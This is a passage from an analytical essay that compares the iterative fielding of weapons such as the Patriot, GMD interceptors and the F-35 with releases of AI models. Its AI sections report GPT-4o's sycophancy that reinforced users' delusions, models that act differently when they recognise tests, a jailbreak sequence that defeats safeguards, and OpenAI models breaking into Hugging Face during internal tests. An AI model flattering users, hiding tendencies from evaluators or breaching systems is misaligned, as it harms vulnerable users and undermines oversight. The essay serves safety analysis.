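The Navy therefore learned about A-RCI's faults in two ways, one faster than the other. Recordings, trouble calls and complaints from sonar operators could influence the next version, but full operational tests often came too late to do so, even though they exposed faults that the quicker methods had missed. The early gains are good evidence that steady upgrades can beat waiting for a complete replacement. There is much weaker evidence that the Navy learned from every later upgrade how to improve the next one.

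### The Patriot at Dhahran

The Navy worked on its submarines' sonar in peacetime. The Army had much less time with the Patriot, an air-defense missile system that it sent to Saudi Arabia and Israel before and during the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, and they expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. During the war, crews kept it in fixed positions, often running for days, to stop Iraqi Scud missiles that flew more than twice as fast as the targets it was designed for.

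On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a small error in how the system's computer kept time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment a crew switched it on. To predict a missile's path, it converted that count into seconds, using registers (temporary storage for calculations) that held only 24 binary digits. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimal, so the conversion lost a little time. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth counted.

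That becomes important after a long run. In one hour the computer counts 36,000 tenths, and the error is 0.0034 seconds. In 100 hours it counts 3.6 million, so the error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

Once the Patriot's radar had detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used its clock to predict where the object would appear next and examined only that area, called the range gate. An error in time moved the gate away from the missile by roughly the error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the approximate Scud speed it gives elsewhere. At that speed, an error of 0.343 seconds moves the gate by almost 700 meters.

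Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. Officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The last column of the table extends the Israeli figure in the same way.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (meters) | Shift as share of gate |
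|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its error was about five times the limit.

The Army had known about the fault for two weeks. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. Engineers found the cause and released corrected software on 16 February.

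The software then had to travel by air and road through a war zone. On 21 February, the office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its target, so they saw no need for more detail. They also hadn't used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. The Scud struck on 25 February, and the corrected software arrived in Dhahran the next day.

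Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A warning to restart every eight hours would have protected them until the software arrived. The battery might still have missed the Scud, but it would have had a chance to track it.

Patriot supports the first premise, since its use in the Gulf exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that might appear after long use. Such a test before the war could have found this fault too, without any Scud attacks. The testers had missed it because they were wrong about how people would use the system, and the first users showed them what to test.

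### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI could deliver a repair much more easily when it released a faulty version of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The company began the update on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it supported their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

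OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It explains that the update had generally done well in the company's standard evaluations, including those for behavior. A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like the new one. OpenAI had focused its safety tests mainly on harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

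Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable numbers, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of the work was finished within five days of the first release.

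OpenAI could withdraw the model before it understood the fault because it had an older version to restore. The Army could not do this with the Patriot, because the older software contained the same error. OpenAI's second account still gave only an early assessment of the cause. The company had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, and it believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

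This complicates the claim that real use exposes faults. The A/B test was real use, but it was small and measured the wrong things, and it made the faulty model look better. Thumbs-up ratings, which a developer might expect to reveal problems, had probably helped create this one. The wider release exposed the problem because many more people used the model and the company looked at more than their ratings.

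OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgment, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also planned to add a trial stage for volunteers in some cases. These lessons are useful, but the company could have learned some of them without giving the update to everyone, because it already had testers who sensed a problem and published principles that discouraged sycophancy.

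### Harm that took longer to find

Users could recognize the flattery in a single conversation. Serious harm to a vulnerable person is harder to see, partly because it may develop over many conversations. Someone whose delusions are supported by a chatbot may also think it is finally telling the truth, so they have little reason to report a fault and might even give the answer a thumbs-up.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanations, discussed *Rolling Stone*'s accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. ChatGPT had been doing this before the April update, but the commentary argued that the update had made it much worse. The accounts were individual stories, and the commentator did not know how common such cases were.

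Three months after OpenAI withdrew the update, outsiders were still trying to assess the damage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published on 30 July, aimed to identify the harms from sycophancy and compare the company's promises with its actions. An article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers had prompted the brief.

OpenAI also acknowledged learning that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The Patriot's designers had similarly misjudged how long people would leave the system running.

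Restoring the older model removed whatever the April update had added, but not any harm the older model was already causing. To find that harm, somebody would have had to track how vulnerable users fared over time. If a model harmed one in 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users, 5,000 people would suffer, yet their cases could easily go unnoticed among everyone else's ordinary conversations.

### Where speed matters

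Engineers repaired the Patriot's software in five days, and OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The cases differed most in detecting the fault and delivering the fix. The finished Patriot repair took another ten days to reach Dhahran. OpenAI could switch all users to the old model from its own servers, but it could recognize only some kinds of harm in a weekend.

Dillard and Ford (2007), in *From Amorphous to Defined*, argued that buying in steps is most promising for products that are easy to change and cost almost nothing to reproduce. Software fits this description well. The Patriot repair was also software, but being cheap to copy didn't help soldiers who hadn't yet received it. The developer of a hosted model avoids this delivery delay.

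When a fix is slow to arrive, an interim warning can save lives if it tells people exactly what to do. The Patriot office had enough data to give crews a time limit but did not calculate one. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts before the release but gave more weight to the ratings. In both cases the developer received a warning before the worst of the harm and misjudged how serious it was, an error that faster reporting alone would not have corrected.

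Quick repairs also need checking, because they can introduce new faults. OpenAI avoided most of that risk by returning to a version it knew. The Navy took a bigger risk when it sent its new sonar software to submarines without operational testing. A developer that keeps releasing repairs faster than anyone can test them may not know whether it is learning.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the Pentagon's DOT&E says it will work with manufacturers to build diagnostics into software-heavy weapons, so that it can find faults sooner and inform later development. It also plans to use data from early releases in its assessments. Recorders would have helped the American Patriot crews find faults early too, and they did help the Navy find out what its sonar operators were missing.

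Early release of hosted AI models, which can be updated within hours, helps most with faults that users can recognize and have a reason to report. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o quickly, but that did little to help people whose harm nobody had noticed.

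## Faults that ordinary use does not expose

The Patriot's clock error appeared in a mild form, in the Israeli data, before it killed anyone. The second premise behind iterative deployment is that dangerous faults usually appear in mild or frequent forms first. This premise fits the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) poorly. The United States built GMD to stop long-range missiles aimed at its own territory and began putting it on duty in 2004, but the system has yet to face an enemy missile.

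### How an interceptor works

GMD has 44 interceptors in underground silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study for the American Physical Society, describes what would happen if North Korea launched a missile at an American city. Satellites and radars near the launch site would detect it within about a minute. Once its engines burned out, the missile would release its warhead, along with debris and perhaps decoys. Larger radars would track these objects, and control centers would use the tracks to predict the warhead's path, then launch one or more interceptors towards a point on it.

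Each interceptor is a rocket that reaches about 7.2 kilometers per second and then releases a "kill vehicle" 1.4 meters long. The kill vehicle has no explosive and must hit the warhead directly. Its infrared sensor detects the objects ahead as points of light only about a minute before impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Its computer compares the objects with stored information about how the warhead should look and selects one. Small thrusters then steer the vehicle into that object's path. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012), the vehicle and the warhead can approach each other at 10 kilometers per second, which puts them 600 kilometers apart a minute before impact and 10 meters apart a thousandth of a second before.

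Crews can check the electronics of an interceptor in its silo, rehearse a launch and see how the parts age. But the booster never fires, the kill vehicle never separates from it, and the sensor never has to find a warhead in space. Ten years in a silo can therefore reveal a good deal about corrosion but almost nothing about guidance. Only a flight can test the guidance, and each flight uses up an interceptor.

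### On duty before the first hit

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Missile Defense Agency to begin fielding a defense in 2004. The agency took an evolutionary approach, with a new block of capability every two years. Its original plan for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system required a successful end-to-end test, using interceptors like those it would field, before any decision to produce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that, to meet the deadline, the agency matured the technology and designed, tested and built the system at the same time. The Pentagon had effectively suspended its normal acquisition rules for the agency.

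The first block ended in December 2005. GAO reported the following March that the agency could not estimate how well GMD would perform, because it still had not completed a successful end-to-end test. The agency's own audits also raised doubts about the interceptors already in silos. They found that design requirements were unclear and sometimes incomplete, and that engineers had controlled design changes poorly.

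The table below lists all 20 intercept tests. It combines the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) with details from Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), compiled for the physicists' study. The last result comes from the agency's *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023). CE-I and CE-II are the first and second fielded versions of the kill vehicle.

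| Date | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Oct 1999 | Prototype | Hit |
| 19 Jan 2000 | Prototype | Miss: sensor cooling failed |
| 8 Jul 2000 | Prototype | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| 14 Jul 2001 | Prototype | Hit |
| 3 Dec 2001 | Prototype | Hit |
| 15 Mar 2002 | Prototype | Hit |
| 14 Oct 2002 | Prototype | Hit |
| 11 Dec 2002 | Prototype | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| 15 Dec 2004 | Prototype | Interceptor did not launch |
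| 14 Feb 2005 | Prototype | Interceptor did not launch |
| 1 Sep 2006 | CE-I | Glancing blow |
| 28 Sep 2007 | CE-I | Hit |
| 5 Dec 2008 | CE-I | Hit |
| 31 Jan 2010 | CE-II | Miss: kill vehicle and radar problems |
| 15 Dec 2010 | CE-II | Miss: guidance error in the final seconds |
| 5 Jul 2013 | CE-I | Kill vehicle did not separate |
| 22 Jun 2014 | CE-II | Hit |
| 30 May 2017 | CE-II Block I | Hit |
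| 25 Mar 2019 | CE-II Block I and CE-II | Hit, with two interceptors |
| 11 Dec 2023 | Upgraded interceptor | Hit |

That makes 11 clear hits in 20 tests, which matches the physicists' count. The agency claimed 12 successes in 19 attempts by August 2021. It counts the 2006 glancing blow as a hit, although DOT&E judged that it would not have destroyed the warhead. The agency also appears to count the two 2019 interceptors separately and to leave out the failed December 2004 launch, when an intercept was not an objective.

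So the agency was putting interceptors into silos during a run of three failures from December 2002 to February 2005. The version in the silos did not clearly destroy a target until September 2007, about three years after the first interceptor went on duty.

### Twelve interceptors from a faulty design

In 2004, before engineers had finished proving the CE-I, the agency committed to developing, producing and fielding the CE-II. It wanted to update certain components, some of which were becoming obsolete, but the new parts also changed how the kill vehicle performed. The CE-II missed its target in both of its 2010 tests. The agency stopped deliveries in 2011, after 12 interceptors, and its investigation concluded that the design did not work as intended.

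The tests had used up two of the 12. A program official told GAO that retrofitting the other ten would cost about $18 million each, or $180 million in all. GAO also reported that the cost of the flight tests to confirm that the CE-II worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. Lewis and Grego put the first test at $236 million or $310 million, the second at $360 million and the June 2014 test, which hit its target, at $269 million. These total $865 million to $939 million and may not include the cost of investigating the failures. The Pentagon had meant the CE-II to be ready in fiscal year 2009.

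The older CE-I interceptors had problems too. The agency had to retrofit and refurbish them, and in July 2013, about nine years after the type went on duty, one failed to separate from its booster. GAO noted in 2012 that every GMD flight test so far had revealed a problem that led to a change in the interceptor's hardware or software. The agency was learning a great deal about the weapon from flight tests rather than from its years in service.

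### Few tests, and a cancelled replacement

In a real attack, crews plan to fire several interceptors at each incoming missile. The agency first tested this in March 2019, about fifteen years after fielding began. The first interceptor destroyed the target and the second hit one of the remaining objects, as its designers intended. The test also produced some unexpected results, which DOT&E recommended investigating. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) explains why such lessons came slowly. Early plans called for up to four GMD flight tests a year, but the average was less than one. Across all its programs, the agency carried out only 37 percent of the past decade's flight tests as originally planned.

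By then it had also lost its planned replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. To save money, the agency used commercial parts and components from a Navy interceptor. Specialists at Johns Hopkins University had described the risks of such parts in May 2010, while the Navy's missile was in development. The agency waived the requirements that would have forced a redesign of that missile, then used the same components in the new kill vehicle. At a design review in March 2017, the program concluded that it would almost entirely mitigate the risks. A member of the review panel warned that the schedule left too little time if the program was wrong. Preliminary test data in October 2018 showed that the parts were a significant risk. The panel member, by then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, terminated the program in August 2019. The estimated cost had grown from $0.87 billion to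 $2.91 billion, and the agency had already spent $1.21 billion.

The failure was expensive, but no faulty kill vehicle of this type reached a silo. People found the problem through expert analysis and component tests, without waiting for an attack. The cancellation, however, left the agency short of spare interceptors, which made it harder to test the ones it had.

Lockheed Martin is now developing another replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) criticized the agency for testing it with simulations that did not fully represent how crews would use it. In April 2026 the agency's director told senators that the program was 18 months behind and that engineers were finding problems with the rocket motor and sensors as they moved into manufacturing. The company expected the design to pass its critical review by the end of the year and the interceptor to enter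 service by 2030, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

The existing interceptors remain on duty. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, mentions only one GMD intercept that year, a simulated one in June. DOT&E had rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency is now revising its plans so that it can test more often.

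The shorter-range defenses, by comparison, operated through the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel in 2025. Use can teach a great deal when missiles are being fired. DOT&E reports that studying how the wider missile defense system performed in real events has been "highly valuable", both for improving its software and for deciding what to test next.

### The case for a rudimentary defense

In 2002 the United States had no defense in service that could stop a long-range missile in flight. The Bush administration argued that the country urgently needed protection from missiles that North Korea, Iran or Iraq might field. If an attack could come before a mature system was ready, a defense that worked half the time was better than none, and it might also make an attacker less sure of success.

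Some evidence supports this view. DOT&E now judges that GMD has demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all the supporting sensors are working. DOT&E was similarly favorable in early 2016, but a few weeks later GAO found that flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both can be right, because an interceptor may be able to hit a missile without being reliable enough to depend on.

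If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of a hit, as the 11 hits in 20 tests might suggest, and failures are independent, the chance that four will all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 percent. But APS points out that extra interceptors do not help if they share a design flaw or can't distinguish the warhead from decoys. Four CE-II interceptors with the guidance fault of December 2010 might all have missed for the same reason. Decoys would also use up the supply, since 44 interceptors are enough for only about ten suspicious objects at four or five interceptors each.

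An unreliable defense can also do harm if leaders trust it too much. A president who believes the figure of 96 percent may take risks in a crisis that would be foolish if the true figure were 40 percent. APS therefore argues that leaders need reliable evidence of how well the system works before they include it in their war plans.

On balance, the need for protection was a reasonable argument for fielding something in 2004, but a much weaker one for buying dozens of interceptors before their designs had worked. That argument does not depend on learning anything from the interceptors in the silos, so it does not support the second premise. It also does not transfer easily to AI. If an interceptor misses, the city is no worse off than with no defense, as long as nobody was counting on a hit, but a faulty AI model can cause harm that would not have happened without it.

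### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a product has worked every time so far. The number of trials limits how high its true failure rate could be. If a fault has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound by asking what value of *p* would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

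(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

GMD has hit its target in each of its last four tests. The exact formula puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53 percent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 75 percent, but it is too rough for so few trials.) Four hits in a row are consistent with a system that fails about half the time. Even this bound is generous to the system, because the count starts just after a failure and the four tests did not all use the same version.

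The agency would need about 30 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. At the past pace of 20 tests in 25 years, that would take more than 37 years. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 300 such tests. APS estimates that each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so 300 would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, compared with an expected cost of about $90 billion for the whole system.

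AI developers have far more trials. Suppose a model has a million conversations and never gives a user dangerous help. The upper bound on its failure rate is then three in a million. That is an excellent record by the standards of missile defense, but if the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 had one conversation a week each, they would reach a billion conversations in two weeks.

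| Conversations without a fault | 95% upper bound on the rate | Faults this permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A million conversations without a fault are therefore compatible with as many as 3,000 faults in the next billion, though the true number may be zero. Whether 3,000 is acceptable depends on the fault. Giving 3,000 people a bad soup recipe would do little harm, but if the model gave 3,000 people working instructions for making a dangerous virus, just one of them might cause a catastrophe.

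The last row is an example of a more general problem. To be 95 percent confident that a given number of future uses will produce at most one fault on average, a developer needs about three times that many past uses without a fault. A small trial before a wide release cannot provide that many. To show that the danger from a severe fault was small, the developer would have to expose the public to that danger.

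These figures also assume that people notice every fault. If they notice only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and a million conversations with no noticed faults are consistent with up to 30,000 faults in a billion. Many of the people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged would not have reported a fault, and someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon has good reason not to report it.

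### When the next trial is different

The 3/*N* rule applies only if future trials resemble past ones, and GMD's tests do not closely resemble an attack. According to APS, the agency timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. Only two tests had used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. A night test in December 2002 failed because the kill vehicle did not separate, and in 2020 GAO still listed a night intercept among the tests GMD needed.

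An enemy could attack at night, fire several missiles at once and use decoys that look like the warhead. A thousand more hits on sunlit targets would reveal little about how the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system would handle such an attack. Its chance of failing in an attack depends partly on the enemy, who is trying to make it fail and can read about past tests.

The same is true of deliberate misuse of AI. Suppose that a particular twenty-word sequence makes a model ignore its safeguards. A million ordinary users never type it, so no failures are recorded, and the bound of three in a million may well be correct for people like them. Then an attacker finds the sequence, which works every time, and posts it online. The failure rate now depends on how many people want to use it, and the first million conversations contained no information about that.

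Conditions can also change without an attacker. The email assistant in the earlier example might handle a million messages safely before the company lets it pay bills. A mistake that used to produce an awkward reply can now empty a bank account. The company may also have replaced the model, and would then have to start its count of safely handled messages again from zero.

Ordinary use is therefore good at exposing frequent, visible faults such as GPT-4o's flattery. It is much less useful for finding faults that appear only with a rare user or an unusual opportunity. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, may be such a fault. A model might behave well in every ordinary conversation because none of them gives it a chance to misbehave.

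### An experiment that cannot be repeated

An irrecoverable failure may leave no later version in which to apply its lesson. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author speaks personally and not for the whole institute, uses this point against OpenAI's claim that safety is a science that learns from deployment. It argues that if an experiment is likely to kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". Science can also draw on existing evidence, and the essay gives the example of the history of life over the last 50,000 years, which suggests that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones.

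The essay is most persuasive about OpenAI's plan to use more capable AI to help make still more capable AI safe. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve that problem, or to cause a global catastrophe. If causing a catastrophe takes less capability, every release may go well until one that nobody can correct. The earlier successes would not show that the next release was safe, because those models were never capable of the catastrophe. The essay concludes that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't, and should not expect critics to prove the danger.

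Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that catastrophic abilities and tendencies are unlikely to appear fully formed. If progress is continuous, as OpenAI believes, a model that is bad at deceiving its developers should come before one that is good at it. Researchers can study the weaker model in a controlled setting, as engineers tested the parts of the Redesigned Kill Vehicle on the ground.

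Events in 2026 support this reply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a limited and survivable form of a failure that could be far worse with a more capable model, and OpenAI cited the break-in as a reason to slow down. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of MIRI's argument, in which nothing useful about catastrophic failure can be learned in advance.

But the break-in, like the early signs of Astra's cyber abilities, came from internal tests. Both cases are evidence that developers should study models carefully before release, and they do little to show that release itself is a good way to find severe faults. The break-in also shows that the controls on such tests can fail.

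Controlled tests may also be becoming less informative, since Bengio and colleagues found that models recognize them more often. Unlike an interceptor, an AI model may behave better because engineers are watching it. If so, researchers could see mild forms of a dangerous tendency in weak models, then stop seeing them in stronger models that had learned to hide it.

The MIRI paper also objects to the word "continuous". OpenAI expects AI to change the world more within a few years than it has changed since the 1500s. Even if each step follows smoothly from the last, developers might have only weeks to study a warning before the next step. GPT-5.6 and Astra were ten weeks apart.

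The objection draws on the long history of intelligent species, which is a reason to take the stakes seriously but does not show which AI model would be the first that people could not control. Applied to every release, the objection would have ruled out releasing GPT-2. It is much stronger for a system with Astra's abilities than for a chatbot that flatters people, and stronger still for a model whose weights are public.

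GMD's test record suggests another reason to be cautious about the reply. In five of its nine unsuccessful tests, the interceptor either did not launch or did not release its kill vehicle. Those tests revealed faults in software, silo equipment and separation, but nothing about guidance in the last seconds before impact, because no kill vehicle got that far. Engineers had to fix the early faults before they could see the later ones. Similarly, a weak AI model may fail at the first step of a break-in. Researchers can learn from how it tried, but they can't learn what a stronger model would do once inside until some model gets in.

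## Buying in quantity before the design is proven

The third premise behind iterative deployment is that developers can correct faults before those faults do much harm. With weapons, this depends largely on how many units the factory has delivered when someone finds the fault. When the CE-II interceptor failed its tests, the Missile Defense Agency had to repair the ten it had left. The F-35 fighter program had delivered hundreds of aircraft before it finished operational testing, and the Navy bought dozens of Littoral Combat Ships before most of the equipment they were meant to carry was ready.

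### What a late discovery costs

Suppose a factory builds *r* units a year, all with the same fault, and *t* years pass before someone finds it. The number of units needing repair is

*N* = *r* × *t*.

If each repair costs *c*, the total cost is

*C* = *N* × *c* = *r* × *t* × *c*.

According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022), the Pentagon was planning to acquire up to 152 F-35s a year before it had finished testing them. At the maximum rate, if somebody found a fault 18 months after the first faulty aircraft left the factory, 228 aircraft (152 × 1.5) would need repair. At an illustrative $2 million per aircraft, the repairs would cost $456 million.

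The factory usually keeps building the faulty design for a while after the flaw is discovered, because engineers have to design a fix and change the production line. The delay *t* should therefore run until the factory builds the first corrected aircraft. An F-35 spokesman told the reporter Drew in 2015 that the program was trying to shorten this period, and that doing so "saves a large amount of money".

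A buyer can also reduce repair costs by building more slowly. In late 2011 a Pentagon review panel recommended holding American orders at 30 aircraft a year until the design was proven, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. The table compares that rate with 152 a year, using the same assumed repair cost.

| Delay before corrected aircraft appear | Repairs at 30 a year | Cost | Repairs at 152 a year | Cost |
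|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 | $30 million | 76 | $152 million |
| 18 months | 45 | $90 million | 228 | $456 million |
| 3 years | 90 | $180 million | 456 | $912 million |

Doubling the delay doubles the repair bill but quadruples the time crews spend flying with the fault, and so the opportunities for an accident. If aircraft enter service at a steady rate of *r* a year, then after a delay of *t* years there are *rt* of them, and each has flown for *t*/2 years on average. Together they have flown for *r* × *t*²/2 aircraft-years with the fault. At 152 aircraft a year, that is 171 aircraft-years after 18 months and 684 after three years.

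### Hundreds of F-35s before the tests were over

The Pentagon began developing the F-35 in 2001, with one version each for the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. It started without a solid design or adequate knowledge of the critical technologies, as GAO warned in 2005. It also planned from the start to build aircraft while engineers were still testing and changing them.

Officials accepted this overlap because they expected computer modeling to remove most faults before flight. But Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?* quotes the 2011 panel's conclusion that the program was still discovering problems at a rate "more typical of early design experience on previous aircraft". By then the Pentagon had ordered 58 aircraft and planned to order another 485 before testing ended.

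The Pentagon did slow production, though by less than the panel wanted. Between 2007 and 2012 it put off building 450 aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). But Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had still delivered 140 aircraft by spring 2015, with about 40 percent of the flight testing left to do. Developmental flight tests, which help engineers finish a design, ended in April 2018. Formal operational testing began that December, and almost 500 aircraft were in service while it was under way, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020).

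The last part of the operational tests required a simulator, because the Pentagon could not reproduce enough modern air defenses on a test range. The simulator was supposed to be ready by the end of 2017. In December 2021 it still had 54 known faults, and officials had decided that engineers had to fix 32 of them before pilots could fly the remaining 64 test missions. Lockheed delivered 142 aircraft that year, while the tests were still unfinished.

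The pilots completed those missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, twelve years later than it had planned in 2001. By then the program had delivered over 990 aircraft to the United States and its allies, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). Officials had called production "low-rate" until then, but it had been at or near the full rate for several years, so the approval changed little in the factory.

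The aircraft was still not dependable after it was approved. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. That measure depends on maintenance as well as design, so the overlap between development and production can't explain the whole decline.

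### Cracks that no pilot had seen

Engineers found the most serious structural faults in ground tests. To find out how long an airframe will last, they put one in a rig and repeatedly apply the loads it would bear in flight. The F-35 was meant to fly for 8,000 hours, and the program planned to test each version for three such lifetimes.

The Marine Corps version, the F-35B, never reached its third lifetime of testing. Its test airframe had needed so many repairs and changes to its bulkheads, the internal frames that carry heavy loads, that it no longer resembled the production aircraft, so the program cancelled the rest of the test and ordered another airframe. Engineers also stopped testing the Navy version during its third lifetime, after finding more cracks in a frame that had already cracked once. DOT&E reported in its fiscal year 2019 review that tests on all three versions had led to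 changes in the production design, some as late as the twelfth production lot, and to retrofits of aircraft in service.

Lockheed built F-35Bs with a redesigned wing structure from the ninth production lot onwards. Earlier aircraft needed strengthening, without which some might last as little as 2,100 hours, about a quarter of their intended life, according to DOT&E findings reported by FlightGlobal. The planned treatments included laser shock peening, which compresses the metal's surface with laser pulses so that cracks form less easily.

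Early fielding did almost nothing to reveal these cracks, because the aircraft in service had flown too few hours to develop them. The test rig had already simulated years more flying. The Pentagon would have found the same cracks if it had built only a few aircraft, and it would have had fewer to strengthen.

Using the F-35 did expose other faults. Air Force units found cracks near the gun on newer aircraft after firing it, and the service restricted those guns to combat use. In September 2018 an F-35B crashed in South Carolina because of a defective fuel tube. The military corrected this fault quickly, but only after losing an aircraft. It grounded the whole fleet the next month, inspected the tubes and replaced the bad ones.

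### The official bill

The Pentagon sends Congress an annual estimate of the F-35's concurrency costs, mainly the cost of retrofitting early aircraft to fix faults found in testing. The table's figures come from accounts of those estimates in Drew, Breaking Defense, Inside Defense and Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B*.

| Date of estimate | Concurrency cost |
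|---|---|
| September 2012 | $2.57 billion |
| May 2013 | $1.75 billion |
| February 2014 | $1.65 billion |
| March 2015 | $1.69 billion |
| 2016 | $1.76 billion |
| March 2017 | $1.44 billion |
| March 2018 | $1.41 billion |

The whole program was then expected to cost over $406 billion to develop and buy, so the 2018 retrofit figure is about a third of one percent of the total. In 2012, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* put the cost at $69 billion for the 365 aircraft that the Pentagon planned to buy before developmental flight testing ended. Retrofits come to about 2 percent of that, which is a fairer comparison because it covers the early aircraft alone.

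The official estimate leaves out some costs, however. The 2018 report included the cost of putting a fix into aircraft but not the engineering work of designing it. The 2015 report covered only American aircraft, and included only the government's share where Lockheed had agreed to pay half. Inside Defense reported that officials once cut the estimate by $400 million in 11 months, partly because some expected faults had never appeared and partly because they had stopped counting the work of taking apart and inspecting test airframes. In 2018 they added back about $40 million for the F-35B.

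The estimate also assumes that someone will make the repairs. In 2017 the head of the F-35 program said that his office was considering leaving 108 early Air Force jets as they were, because upgrading them would take money from new ones. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* that those jets had cost $21.4 billion. The program office replied that it knew of no such option under consideration and that its own analysis favored upgrading them. Two years later, DOT&E still listed the older configuration among those in service. It said that overlap had left the program with three configurations that would need support indefinitely, or until the military modified or retired the aircraft.

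At the end of 2021 the program also had four critical deficiencies and 822 lesser ones unresolved, and it did not intend to fix all of them. A buyer with hundreds of aircraft already in service may accept a fault that it would have corrected during design.

### The case for overlap

The Pentagon had good reasons to start production early. Workers could move straight from assembling test aircraft to assembling production aircraft, without a gap in which the factory stood idle and skilled people left. They would also learn to build faster as output rose. The price of an Air Force F-35 did fall, from $241.2 million in the first production lot to $77.9 million in the fourteenth. But bulk orders and investment in cheaper manufacturing also helped, so an early start alone can't explain the fall.

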